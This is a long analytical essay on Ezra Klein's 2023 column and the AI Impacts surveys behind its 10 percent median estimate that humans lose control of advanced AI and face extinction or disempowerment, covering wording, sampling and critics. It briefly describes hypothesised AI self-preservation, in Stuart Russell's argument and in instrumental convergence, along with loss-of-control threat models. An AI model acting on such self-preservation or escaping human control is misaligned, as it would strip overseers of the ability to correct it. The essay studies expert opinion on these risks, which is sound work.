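# Ezra Klein's "This Changes Everything" (2023) and the 10 percent AI extinction figure

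## What Klein argued and how he used the number

In *This Changes Everything*, an opinion column published in the *New York Times* on 12 March 2023, Ezra Klein argued that artificial intelligence (AI) was about to change society faster than society could respond. He cited a 2022 survey in which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers how likely they thought it was that humans would fail to control advanced AI and, as a result, go extinct or suffer a similarly severe loss of power. The median answer was 10 percent. Klein reported this figure correctly, but several later writers misreported it, and their versions are now at least as familiar as his.

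Klein came to AI as a policy journalist. He started as a blogger in the mid-2000s, wrote for *The American Prospect* and *The Washington Post*, co-founded the news site Vox in 2014 and moved to the *Times* in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a strong interest in AI risk, which interviewed him later in 2023. The column appeared a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, according to the magazine Arc, and most of them had never used anything like it.

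Much of the public argument in March 2023 was about whether AI programs were intelligent at all. On 8 March the *Times* published an essay by the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors. A MetaFilter post, *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), summarizes its argument that a program good at producing statistically probable text will never reach human-like intelligence, because it cannot tell the possible from the impossible. A week later a philosophy professor writing in Fortune (2023) traced the fear of machines escaping human control to films like *Terminator 2* and to warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and called it groundless, at least for language models. The survey had been online since the previous August, but few people outside the field had any reason to know of it. The open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models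 came out later in March.

### The argument in order

Klein opened with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, who in 2018 called AI more profound than electricity or fire. He asked readers to suppose for a few minutes that Pichai was right. He thought this was difficult because people expect tomorrow to be like today. He granted that this expectation is nearly always correct, which is why people find it so hard to drop, but he claimed that they can no longer use it to look ten or twenty years ahead, as they once could.

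He also said he meant "artificial intelligence" loosely. He had in mind a world full of programs that feel intelligent to the people using them and that shape or govern much of their lives. This loose usage avoids Chomsky's objection, since a program can upend an office or an election without understanding anything.

To show how fast the change could come, Klein quoted Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had left to found the Alignment Research Center. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a long reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI, Christiano wrote that people badly overestimate how long AI will take to go from a "large impact on the world" to an "unrecognizably transformed world". He thought it "more likely to be years than decades", with a real chance of months. Klein's quotation includes the starting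 point, but a hurried reader will assume that the period began in March 2023. Christiano told a reader of his post that by "large impact" he meant something like a 10 percent rise in GDP or the automation of a significant share of knowledge work, and that AI in 2022 was nowhere near it. He gave the fully transformed world a chance of about 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. The quotation therefore supports Klein's point that the change could be fast once AI has a large impact, but it is little help in predicting when that will happen.

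Klein then compared the moment with the first weeks of Covid, when lockdowns were plainly coming and anyone who told their family to stock up sounded like a crank. He used the comparison to argue that people judge exponential growth badly while living through it, and that deliberation has a natural pace. He suspected that forcing that pace had caused some of the pandemic's political damage. The second point carries over to AI better than the first, because epidemiologists in early 2020 had case counts and a doubling time, while Klein offered no comparable data for AI, only the judgement of people close to the work.

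Klein had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018 and regularly spent time with AI developers. He cites the survey figure while describing their community, which he said had an altered sense of time and consequence. Its members said freely that their work might end in disaster but carried on with it. When he pressed them on why they built AI at all, many told him that they felt a responsibility to "usher this new form of intelligence into the world". *Apocalyptic AI*, from the technology and culture newsletter The Convivial Society, places that passage directly above Robert Oppenheimer's 1954 testimony that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about it afterwards. The comparison is apt, although Klein's developers spoke of a duty rather than the appeal of the work. Later in 2023, Klein gave an explanation closer to Oppenheimer's, telling 80,000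 Hours that he thought people worked on AI because it is "really cool and fun".

Klein then turned from the people building AI to the systems themselves. "We do not understand these systems, and it's not clear we even can," he wrote. He conceded that anyone can describe them in outline, as algorithms trained on digital text to predict the next word, but the details are harder to explain. He quoted the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, who observed that a printout of everything a network does between input and output would run to billions of arithmetic operations, an explanation no one could follow. This is the closest Klein came to saying why control might fail. He listed some possible harms, including help for terrorists and automated control of public infrastructure, but did not explain how a system would come to disempower or kill everyone. The survey result takes the place of that explanation,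 so a reader who wonders whether extinction is a serious possibility has only expert opinion to go on.

Klein moved from the developers' reasons for not stopping to the race among technology companies and between the United States and China. If one competitor slowed down, another would speed up, so any proposal to slow down had come to seem childish. Klein objected that people treat the race as inevitable and then use that inevitability to justify running faster. He took his sharpest line on this from Katja Grace, whom he introduced as an AI safety researcher. She also leads AI Impacts and ran the survey he had quoted earlier, so two of the column's main pieces of evidence come from the same small group. Klein did not mention this connection.

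The line is from an imagined conversation that Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, used to mock her own circle. Her speakers are arrogant enough to think they might build a "god-machine" and remake the world as a paradise, but they think it delusional to ask many people to coordinate on not building one. Klein read the joke as she meant it but left out her accompanying evidence. Grace listed technologies that countries have held back over safety or ethics despite their value, including nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and strep A vaccine trials. She concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Her list would have helped Klein more than her joke did, because his conclusion depends on restraint being possible.

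Klein concluded that humanity must either adapt to these systems much faster or make a collective, enforceable decision to slow their development, and he warned that even doing both might not be enough. He did not say who would enforce the decision, or how. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, two days after the column appeared. The following weekend, Klein put his position more bluntly in *My View on A.I.*, a podcast commentary for The New York Times. He had come to believe that this was "a potentially brief interregnum" before change became far faster than is safe for society. The episodes he recommended with the commentary included conversations with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics of such systems.

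### The survey passage

In a passage of only a few sentences, Klein quoted a question that he said a 2022 survey had put to "A.I. experts". It asks for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". He reported that the median answer was 10 percent. He wrote that he found this hard to fathom, even though he had spoken to many people who would go higher. He then asked whether the reader would work on a technology with a 10 percent chance of "wiping out humanity".

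Everything matches AI Impacts' results page, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), except that last sentence, which changes two things.

Klein's closing question first narrows the outcome. Respondents gave a single probability that covered both human extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them. "Wiping out humanity" covers only extinction, which accounts for at most the full 10 percent, and nobody can tell from the answers how much of it. People who work on the problem distinguish between the two outcomes. Christiano, in the discussion of the post that Klein quoted, put the risk of humans losing control in this way at about 20 percent and thought extinction somewhat less likely. Klein had printed the full wording two sentences earlier, so an attentive reader could notice the change, but people tend to remember the question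 at the end.

Klein's use of the figure also changes whose opinion it appears to be. The respondents were researchers who had published at two large academic conferences on machine learning. The paragraphs on either side of the figure are about the developers Klein had been meeting in the Bay Area, and his question to the reader is essentially the one he kept asking them. The two groups overlap, but there is no reason to expect the same estimates from both. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano says that 10 percent is lower than the estimate of "lots of people who care about AI risk", and Klein's own aside about higher numbers is consistent with that. If anything, then, the survey understates the fears of the developers he was describing. His question can also fairly be put to many of the survey's respondents. The median answer was 10 percent, so at least half of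 those who answered put the chance at 10 percent or more, and they were publishing research in the field at the time.

What Klein left out matters more than either shift. AI Impacts had asked other respondents nearly the same question, without the words about control, and their median answer was 5 percent. An older question about the long-run effect of advanced AI also gave 5 percent for an "extremely bad" result. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, had reported the finding as a range, "5-10%", and called it odd that the narrower question got the higher number. Klein used the top of the range. He had a decent reason, since he was writing about people building what they cannot control, which is what the question asks about. But he could have told readers in one more clause that the figure halves when the wording changes. He also did not say who the experts were,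 or that 738 people had replied, 17 percent of those invited.

Another result on the same page weakens his case for urgency. The respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059, then 37 years away. The question about losing control included no date. Klein used the 10 percent figure in a column about a change that might take years rather than decades, but the researchers who supplied it mostly expected the machines it concerns to be decades away.

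### Whether the argument needs 10 percent

Klein's question to the reader would have had almost as much force if he had printed 5 percent, because it would also be strange to work on something with a one-in-twenty chance of ending humanity. Nothing else in the column depends on the size of the number. He did not multiply it by anything or use it to weigh delay against lost progress.

Christiano's interview contains an argument that does depend on the figure. He starts from a 10 percent risk, supposes that a better-prepared field could cut it to 5 percent, and guesses that one extra researcher might contribute a thousandth of that cut. That gives the researcher a one in 20,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, which Christiano calls a good deal. Starting from a 5 percent risk with the same proportions would halve that chance.

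Klein uses the figure as testimony about what people in the field believe. His argument requires that many of them consider catastrophe a real possibility and keep working anyway. The survey supports this weaker claim even without the question he chose. On the older question, 48 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, although a quarter of all respondents put it at zero. The claim still relies on the roughly one in six invitees who responded, but it does not depend on the wording of a single question.

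Klein anticipated the objection that insiders might be unreliable judges of the risk. He wrote that it was tempting to think these people are nuts, and admitted that he had often thought so himself. People too close to a technology can lose perspective. His example was cryptocurrency, whose promises never made much sense to him but were believed most fervently by the people closest to the code. If the same is true of AI, a high number from insiders is a reason for suspicion.

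Klein answered that crypto had always been an unlikely future in search of a foothold in the present, whereas with AI one need only look closely at what already exists. He pointed to DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, to users who had formed attachments to companion chatbots, and to software already used in policing and sentencing. This is a convincing reply to the charge of empty hype, because crypto's boosters had nothing like the protein result to show. But the suspicion also covers the insiders' forecast of catastrophe, which the examples do much less to support. They show that the technology works and that people will hand decisions to it, but not that the developers can judge the odds of losing control of systems that nobody had yet built.

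## How the survey produced 10 percent

The 10 percent that Klein quoted is the median of 162 answers. The question about losing control went to only some of the 738 researchers who replied to the AI Impacts survey.

### From the author lists to the answers

AI Impacts began with everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Another team wanted to survey the same people, so they were split randomly in half between the two surveys, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025), a journal paper on this survey and its successor. AI Impacts then searched the conference papers, other public data and the records of earlier surveys for email addresses. It wrote to about 4,271 people and accepted answers from 12 June to 3 August 2022. Of those contacted, 17 percent replied, and 536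 of those who replied, or 73 percent, finished the survey.

AI Impacts told participants on the welcome page that the survey would take about 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses". The full list of questions would have taken far longer, so the software gave each person a random subset. People who had taken an earlier survey instead got a slightly longer version with the questions they had seen before, which let AI Impacts compare the same researchers' answers over time.

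Because the survey assigned questions at random, the few people who answer a given question are a fair sample of everyone still taking the survey at that point, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains. A small number of answers makes the results noisy, but it does not mean that the rest refused. The later claim that only 4 percent of those invited responded does not account for this.

### The three questions

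The long-run outcome question, the oldest of the three, dates from the group's first survey in 2016. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, "will at some point exist". They then judged how this would turn out for humanity "in the long run" by dividing 100 percent among five outcomes. These ran from "extremely good", for which the survey gave a rapid rise in human flourishing as an example, to "extremely bad", for which its example was human extinction.

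The 559 people who answered were more hopeful than the coverage of the survey suggests. Their median estimates were 10 percent for an extremely good outcome, 20 percent for one that was good on balance, 15 percent for a neutral one, 10 percent for one that was bad on balance and 5 percent for an extremely bad one. These add up to only 60 percent because the answers for each outcome are ranked separately to find the median. The means add up to 100 percent, apart from rounding, with 50 percent for the two good outcomes combined and 31 percent for the two bad ones.

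For the worst outcome, the mean answer was 14 percent and the median was 5 percent. The mean was higher because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers, which raise a mean without moving a median. Since 48 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more, the median would have doubled to 10 percent if about a dozen more people had answered 10 percent instead of 5.

Grace came to think the wording "ambiguous in retrospect", since people might call many things short of extinction extremely bad. For 2022 she added two questions that named the outcome. Both began "What probability do you put on" and ended "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species?" They differed only in the middle:

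- The general extinction question had "future AI advances". It drew 149 answers, with a median of 5 percent.
- The loss-of-control question, which Klein quoted, had "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". It drew 162 answers, with a median of 10 percent.

Each respondent typed a number into an empty box with a percent sign after it. The survey included no scale to choose from and no example of a small probability, so people mostly had to rely on round numbers.

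In the questionnaire that AI Impacts published, the page asking about extinction comes after two on AI safety. One of them quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system may deliver exactly what people ask for instead of what they want, and would try to keep itself running in order to do so. Respondents whose random subset included that page therefore read a short case for worrying about control before they estimated the probability of extinction. This may have raised the answers to both new questions, but it does not explain why one had a higher median than the other, because the questions were assigned at random.

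### Why the narrower question got the higher number

The general question covers extinction caused by humans failing to control an advanced AI system, as well as other cases, such as people deliberately using AI to kill everyone. Extinction from any advance in AI therefore cannot be less likely than extinction from loss of control, yet the median answer to the general question was half that for the loss-of-control question.

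Different people answered the two questions, 149 in one group and 162 in the other, so no individual contradicted himself. AI Impacts suggests that the gap could be noise, with slightly more worried people happening to land in the second group. It could also come from the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a specific, vivid story more likely than the broader event that includes it. For example, a dam bursting after an earthquake can sound more probable than a dam bursting, because the earthquake is an easy cause to picture. Similarly, "human inability to control" can make extinction sound more probable by giving it a cause.

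In her post, Grace leaned towards explaining the difference as noise. She pointed out that the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent. When most people answer in round numbers, few answers fall between 5 and 10, so a median near that gap will jump from one to the other if a handful of people change their minds. An apparent doubling may therefore reflect a small difference in opinion.

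The sampling error in the median can be estimated from the number of answers. If the 162 people are a random draw from a much larger group of similar researchers, each is as likely to be below that group's true median as above it, like a coin toss. The expected number below the median is 81, with a standard deviation of half the square root of 162, or about 6.4. The count will fall within 1.96 standard deviations of 81, or about 12.5 either way, 95 percent of the time. So with the answers ranked from lowest to highest, the 95 percent interval for the true median runs from about the 69th answer to about the 94th.

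A reader who went through the public dataset counted 62 answers of 20 percent or more. Those fill the places from the 101st upward, so the 94th answer is below 20. Critics have counted exactly 81 answers of 10 percent or more, which would fill the places from the 82nd upward and leave the 69th answer below 10. The interval then runs from somewhere under 10 percent to somewhere under 20. It is easily wide enough to include a true median for this question of 5 percent or close to it. It also rules out a median of 20, so the figure Klein used is at least roughly the right size for the people willing to answer.

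The count of 81 does not fit easily with the published median of 10 percent. With 162 answers ranked from lowest to highest, the median is the average of the 81st and 82nd. If exactly 81 people answered 10 or more, the 82nd answer is the lowest of theirs, presumably 10, and the 81st is below 10. If the 81st were 5, the median would be 7.5. The median would be exactly 10 if AI Impacts had dropped one low answer before calculating it, or had used the higher of the two middle answers. If the count is right, a single respondent made the difference between a median of 10 percent and a lower one.

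### The 2023 rerun

A second round with more people could test whether the gap was noise, and AI Impacts ran one in October 2023. It invited authors from six publication venues instead of two and offered each participant $50. The survey reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, or 15 percent. This time, 95 percent of those who started also finished. The larger pool does not seem to have changed the opinions much, since Grace and colleagues found that people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held views very similar to those of the full sample.

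Almost every respondent to the 2023 survey answered one extinction question. AI Impacts added a third version that year, the general question with "within the next 100 years" at the end. Its results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives the medians and means for that year.

| Question | 2022: answers | 2022: median | 2022: mean | 2023: answers | 2023: median | 2023: mean | 2023: gave at least 10% |
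|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome, "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General extinction | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| General extinction within 100 years | not asked | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The same anomaly recurred, with the same two medians. The last column shows why it looks so large. The share of people giving at least 10 percent was 47 percent for the general question and 51 percent for loss of control. The median reaches 10 percent only when at least half of people give that much or more, so a difference of four percentage points doubles the headline number.

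The means are a better test of whether the gap is real, because they do not jump in this way. In 2022 the loss-of-control mean was 4.8 points higher, but with so few answers the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points, so chance could plausibly have produced it. In 2023 the gap was 3.2 points with a standard error of only about 1.2, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred tries. The shares in the last column are weaker evidence, because a four-point difference is less than two standard errors. The words about control probably do raise people's answers, but by much less than the difference between the medians.

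This makes it unlikely that noise explains the whole anomaly and makes the representativeness heuristic a more plausible explanation, although the rerun cannot show that the heuristic is the cause. Some respondents may have read the two questions differently. Other wording effects in the survey are far larger than this gap of a few percentage points. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better than people by about 2060. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2164, a century later, although the two questions describe nearly the same event.

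Even with more answers, the loss-of-control median was close to dropping below 10 percent. With 661 answers ranked from lowest to highest, the same coin-toss calculation gives an interval from about the 305th answer to the 357th. If 51 percent of the answers were 10 percent or more, those answers start at around the 325th, so the lower end of the interval is below 10 percent. Ten percent is the correct median for both years, but a rerun with equally many people could have produced a lower figure without anyone changing their opinion.

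The question Klein quoted gave no date, so a respondent could have had in mind a catastrophe a thousand years away. The version with a 100-year limit helps to fill this gap. Adding the limit lowered the mean only from 16.2 to 14.4 percent and left the median at 5 percent. Different people answered the two versions, so the results don't show when any one person expected the risk to fall, but as a group the researchers seem to have placed most of it within a century.

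### People who did contradict themselves

No respondent saw more than one extinction question, but in 2023 nearly all of them answered one, along with the question about long-run outcomes. On average, they put 9 percent on an extremely bad outcome. The random half who got the general extinction question put an average of 16.2 percent on extinction or permanent disempowerment. It is hard to see why the second number is so much higher, especially since the long-run question told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should have raised their estimates. A few respondents may consider permanent disempowerment bad but not extremely bad, but that opinion would have to be common to explain the whole difference.

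The form of the questions is a more likely reason. Someone who has to divide 100 percent among five outcomes will give something to each of the moderate ones, leaving little for the last. Someone asked for a single probability doesn't have to divide it this way. Grace and colleagues note that the answers to the long-run and extinction questions were close, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined therefore involved extinction or disempowerment. The medians support that reading, but the 2023 means support it less well and suggest that the same researchers can give noticeably different estimates within 15 minutes.

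### The series from 2016 to 2024

Of the three questions, only the long-run one was asked in all three surveys, and its median for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean rose from 9 percent to 14 in 2022, then fell back to 9 in 2023. The share of respondents giving at least 10 percent also fell, from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023. Klein was quoting the 2022 survey, in which the mean answer to this question was highest. The question he quoted does not show the same drop in 2023, since its median stayed at 10 percent and its mean fell by only about a point.

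The fall is a little surprising, because the 2023 survey came after the release of ChatGPT and two widely publicized open letters about the dangers of AI. Respondents also expected high-level machine intelligence thirteen years sooner than before, giving it an even chance of arriving by 2047. The median for an extremely good outcome dropped from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in both later surveys, a larger change than in the median for an extremely bad outcome.

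In the one comparable survey by another team, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors a similar question in 2019, and the median probability for an extremely bad outcome was lower, at 2 percent. Zhang's team had changed some definitions, including that of high-level machine intelligence, so the difference may come from the wording as much as from the people surveyed.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results after late October 2025 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In the subtitle, it sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The sample was smaller than in 2023 but more than twice the size of the one behind Klein's figure.

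## Whether the number can be trusted: response rates, wording and expertise

In the spring of 2023 several critics checked the survey data and found that the 10 percent figure came from relatively few people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell counted 81 people who had put the chance at 10 percent or higher. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, repeated her count in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, and added that only 162 people had answered the loss-of-control question. In May the writer Mathias Sundin called this a 4 percent response rate; 162 is about 4 percent of the 4,271 people AI Impacts had contacted.

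### How many people answered

The counts are right, but the response rate to worry about is 17 percent, not 4 percent. Response rates matter because people choose whether to take part, and those who do may think differently from those who don't. The software assigned the loss-of-control question at random, so nobody chose whether to get it. Suppose a hospital sends a questionnaire to 1,000 former patients, 170 reply, and a random half of those 170 are asked about the food. Only 85 people will rate the food, but they represent the patients as well as the full 170 do.

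Klein quoted a question that 162 people answered, but the AI Impacts results page does not give the number who saw it. Probably few people skipped it. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, 96 percent of those who saw a typical question in the 2023 survey answered it, and 90 percent answered the most-skipped question. If people skipped questions at similar rates in 2022, about 170 to 180 saw the one Klein quoted.

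Dropouts are a bigger problem, because the 17 percent response rate includes everyone who answered any question. Only 536 people, or 12.5 percent of those invited, finished the survey. If the extinction page came near the end, as it did in 2023, the response rate for this question was closer to 13 percent than 17. That is low, but not unusually so. In the FAQ, Grace cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26 percent, with lower rates for surveys sent to more people.

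Weiss-Blatt also objected that 81 people cannot represent a field of hundreds of thousands, but the size of the field hardly matters. If 81 out of 162 randomly chosen researchers give an answer of at least 10 percent, the margin of error on that half is about eight percentage points either way, whether the field has ten thousand members or a million. The small sample does make the median imprecise, as the interval in the previous section shows. Her objection is stronger if it is about whether the sample was random, because AI Impacts wrote only to authors at two conferences, and most of them did not reply.

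### The people who stayed away

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If many sceptics did the same, the survey would overstate how worried the field is.

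Grace gave her fullest reply in the AI Impacts FAQ in October 2025. She argues that most people could not have declined because of the extinction questions, since they did not know about them. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress". Anyone who opened the survey could look at three pages before having to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95 percent reached the end.

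Her best evidence comes from people with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning the topic had come up in a few conversations at most, the median for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3 percent of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Activists therefore cannot be producing the 5 percent median.

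This is a good answer to the charge that worried people were especially likely to respond, but it does less to rule out that sceptics declined. Someone like Dietterich, who has thought about the risk and considers the questions loaded, would not be in the low-interest group even if he took part. Grace knows of a few such refusals. In 2024 she gave people a link to explain why they were declining, and two of the twelve who used it said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the effects they expected this kind of research to have, namely campaigns to slow AI down and long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems".

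Grace says it is possible, though unlikely, that a tenth of non-respondents stay away because of their views. Suppose this was true in 2023, that all of them were sceptics who would have answered close to zero, and that the other non-respondents thought much like the respondents. The sceptics would then be about 8.5 percent of everyone invited, and the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. Grace reports that the 45th percentile is still 5 percent when the three versions of the extinction question are combined, so her defence holds for that figure. But for the loss-of-control question alone, 49 percent of the 2023 answers were below 10 percent, so the corrected median would be lower than Klein's 10 percent.

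Most of this evidence also comes from 2023, when nearly everyone who started the survey finished it. More than a quarter of those who started the 2022 survey, which Klein quoted, did not finish. They may have been bored, but the high completion rate that Grace relies on does not apply to that survey.

Grace (2023) told a reader that she had kept the 2022 invitation vague too, with no mention of risk or timelines, and had offered most people $50 in the hope of attracting those with no view to express. She doubted that the payment had made much difference. She also sent invitations under different logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI. Each combination of logos had a response rate of 8 to 9 percent before reminders. She admits that this was not a careful experiment. The rates could also have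 been similar if a logo attracted worried people and put off an equal number of sceptics.

Other differences between respondents and non-respondents may have affected the result in different ways. In 2023 women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to reply, but those who did gave higher extinction numbers, so a fuller sample of them would have raised the result. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she does not answer strangers who want more work from her. She suspects that busy senior people are missing in general, which seems likely, but it is not obvious whether their absence raises or lowers the median.

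### What the questions left open

Dietterich objected that respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher accepts. The long-run outcome question does require that assumption, but the question Klein quoted does not, so a researcher who thought such machines impossible could have answered zero.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that AI Impacts had asked about extinction without naming a mechanism or making clear what the AI could do or when. The complaint about mechanism fits the general extinction question best. The loss-of-control question includes a broad cause, but no detail on how control would fail or how that would kill anyone. Neither question defines "advanced", and the 2022 versions give no date, though adding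 a 100-year limit in 2023 barely changed the answers.

Weiss-Blatt singled out "disempowerment of the human species" as vague, and Grace largely agrees. In the FAQ, she says there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. Some respondents wrote in other dangers, and in her experience AI researchers more often worry about things besides extinction. This is a much stronger objection to describing the 10 percent as the chance of "wiping out humanity" than any complaint about dates.

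### One in fifteen million

A respondent can understand a question and still not know how to turn a vague unease into a percentage. Ezra Karger and colleagues found an example in a public survey that accompanied their 2022 forecasting tournament. When they asked for the chance of human extinction in the ordinary way, the median answer was 5 percent. They showed another group examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". That group's median was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

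The experiment changed both the number format and the use of examples, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which mattered. One thought the examples had pulled people towards tiny numbers. Another blamed the format, because people see odds mostly in lotteries, where the chances are usually tiny, and percentages mostly in elections, where they seldom are. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's experts, most of whom had already formed views on the risks.

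Grace doubts that AI researchers who type 5 percent mean something minuscule. She argues that someone who thought the chance was one in a million, but felt they had to give a whole number, would type 0 or 1. It would also be strange, she says, if 5 meant almost zero while the many answers of 10, 20 and 50 were meant literally. She adds that researchers have seen the effect only once. If it were real and lasting, people who had thought harder about AI risk should give much lower numbers, but the respondents who had thought about it most gave similar or slightly higher ones.

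Her point about rounding is weaker than it looks. The public's median was also 5 percent before the researchers changed the format, so people evidently can give 5 percent in one format and a minuscule number in another. They may have no number in mind until the question suggests a range, rather than a tiny probability that they round badly. Her last argument is better, but people who find a risk negligible tend to stop thinking about it, so worried people would be overrepresented among those who have thought hard about it.

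The employee's reassurance about experts with settled views does not easily apply to the AI Impacts sample, since most people who publish machine learning papers do not specialise in catastrophic risk. But showing respondents an example about lightning is no more neutral than giving them an empty box with a percent sign. The experiment gives no reason to prefer 1 in 15 million, but it makes the exact level of the AI Impacts medians hard to defend until someone runs the same test on AI researchers.

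### Asking what worries them most

A team at University College London surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 without asking for probabilities. The team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 sets of answers, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 replies into 51 categories and placed 3.4 percent of them under existential risk. It treats this result as a corrective to the attention that such risks get, and criticises AI Impacts for asking researchers to forecast as if they had privileged knowledge of the future.

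A researcher's greatest worry does not show how probable they think a catastrophe is. Someone who gives loss of control a 10 percent chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, while someone who puts extinction at 1 percent may worry about it most. The 3.4 percent also looks larger beside the other categories, since even the most common, malicious use, reached only 10.6 percent. Two separate categories, "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent), also overlap with the question Klein quoted. Because the team could put one reply in several categories, the three shares together come to at most 8.4 percent.

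Even so, the result is a little awkward for anyone who takes the AI Impacts numbers literally. If half of researchers thought there was at least a one-in-ten chance of losing control of the future, more of them would presumably have mentioned it. Perhaps they think of it as remote, or feel that others are dealing with it. Many may also hold their estimates loosely, giving a number when asked but otherwise worrying about other things.

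Grace points out that the London survey had a response rate of 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for hers. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent for the London survey because they count everyone who started it, while Grace's 4 percent matches the share of invitations that ended up in the analysis. The table shows response rates for the surveys on the same basis.

| Survey | Invited | Started | Finished |
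|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 536 (13%) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | about 2,640 (14%) |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 7,595 (8%) | 5,318 (5%) |

AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question as having "started" its survey. On either measure, its response rates were roughly two to three times those of the London survey, which did not pay respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that some self-selection affected their own results, so their survey cannot show how a fully representative sample would have answered AI Impacts' questions.

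### What AI researchers are experts in

Machine learning researchers know how to build existing AI systems, but the loss-of-control question is about future systems and how well companies and governments would manage them. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and AI Impacts did not ask them to back up their numbers.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not base policy on these estimates, because an expert's number is no better grounded than anyone else's. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can work out the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. Anyone estimating the chance of human extinction from AI has neither past cases nor a comparable theory to work from.

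Forecasting tournaments have not solved this problem. In the same summer as the survey, Karger's team brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and paid them to persuade one another. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, against 0.38 percent for the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk, so a forecaster's record so far does not show whether to trust their extinction estimate.

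Many AI researchers do not know the arguments for the risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, and 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that better explanations might change minds, but people who find the subject implausible also have little reason to read about it. His sample was small, and he recruited most of its safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship.

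In the FAQ, Grace calls researchers' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and she says that answers so far apart must mostly be wrong. She does not claim that researchers can forecast extinction, but she values their predictions because people used to assume that nobody working in AI was worried. She told TIME (2024) that the public may have had a less accurate idea of researchers' opinions before the surveys. She also argues that governments cannot avoid guessing, because a decision to speed up or regulate a technology already depends on someone's estimate of the harm. She would rather use the guesses of many informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

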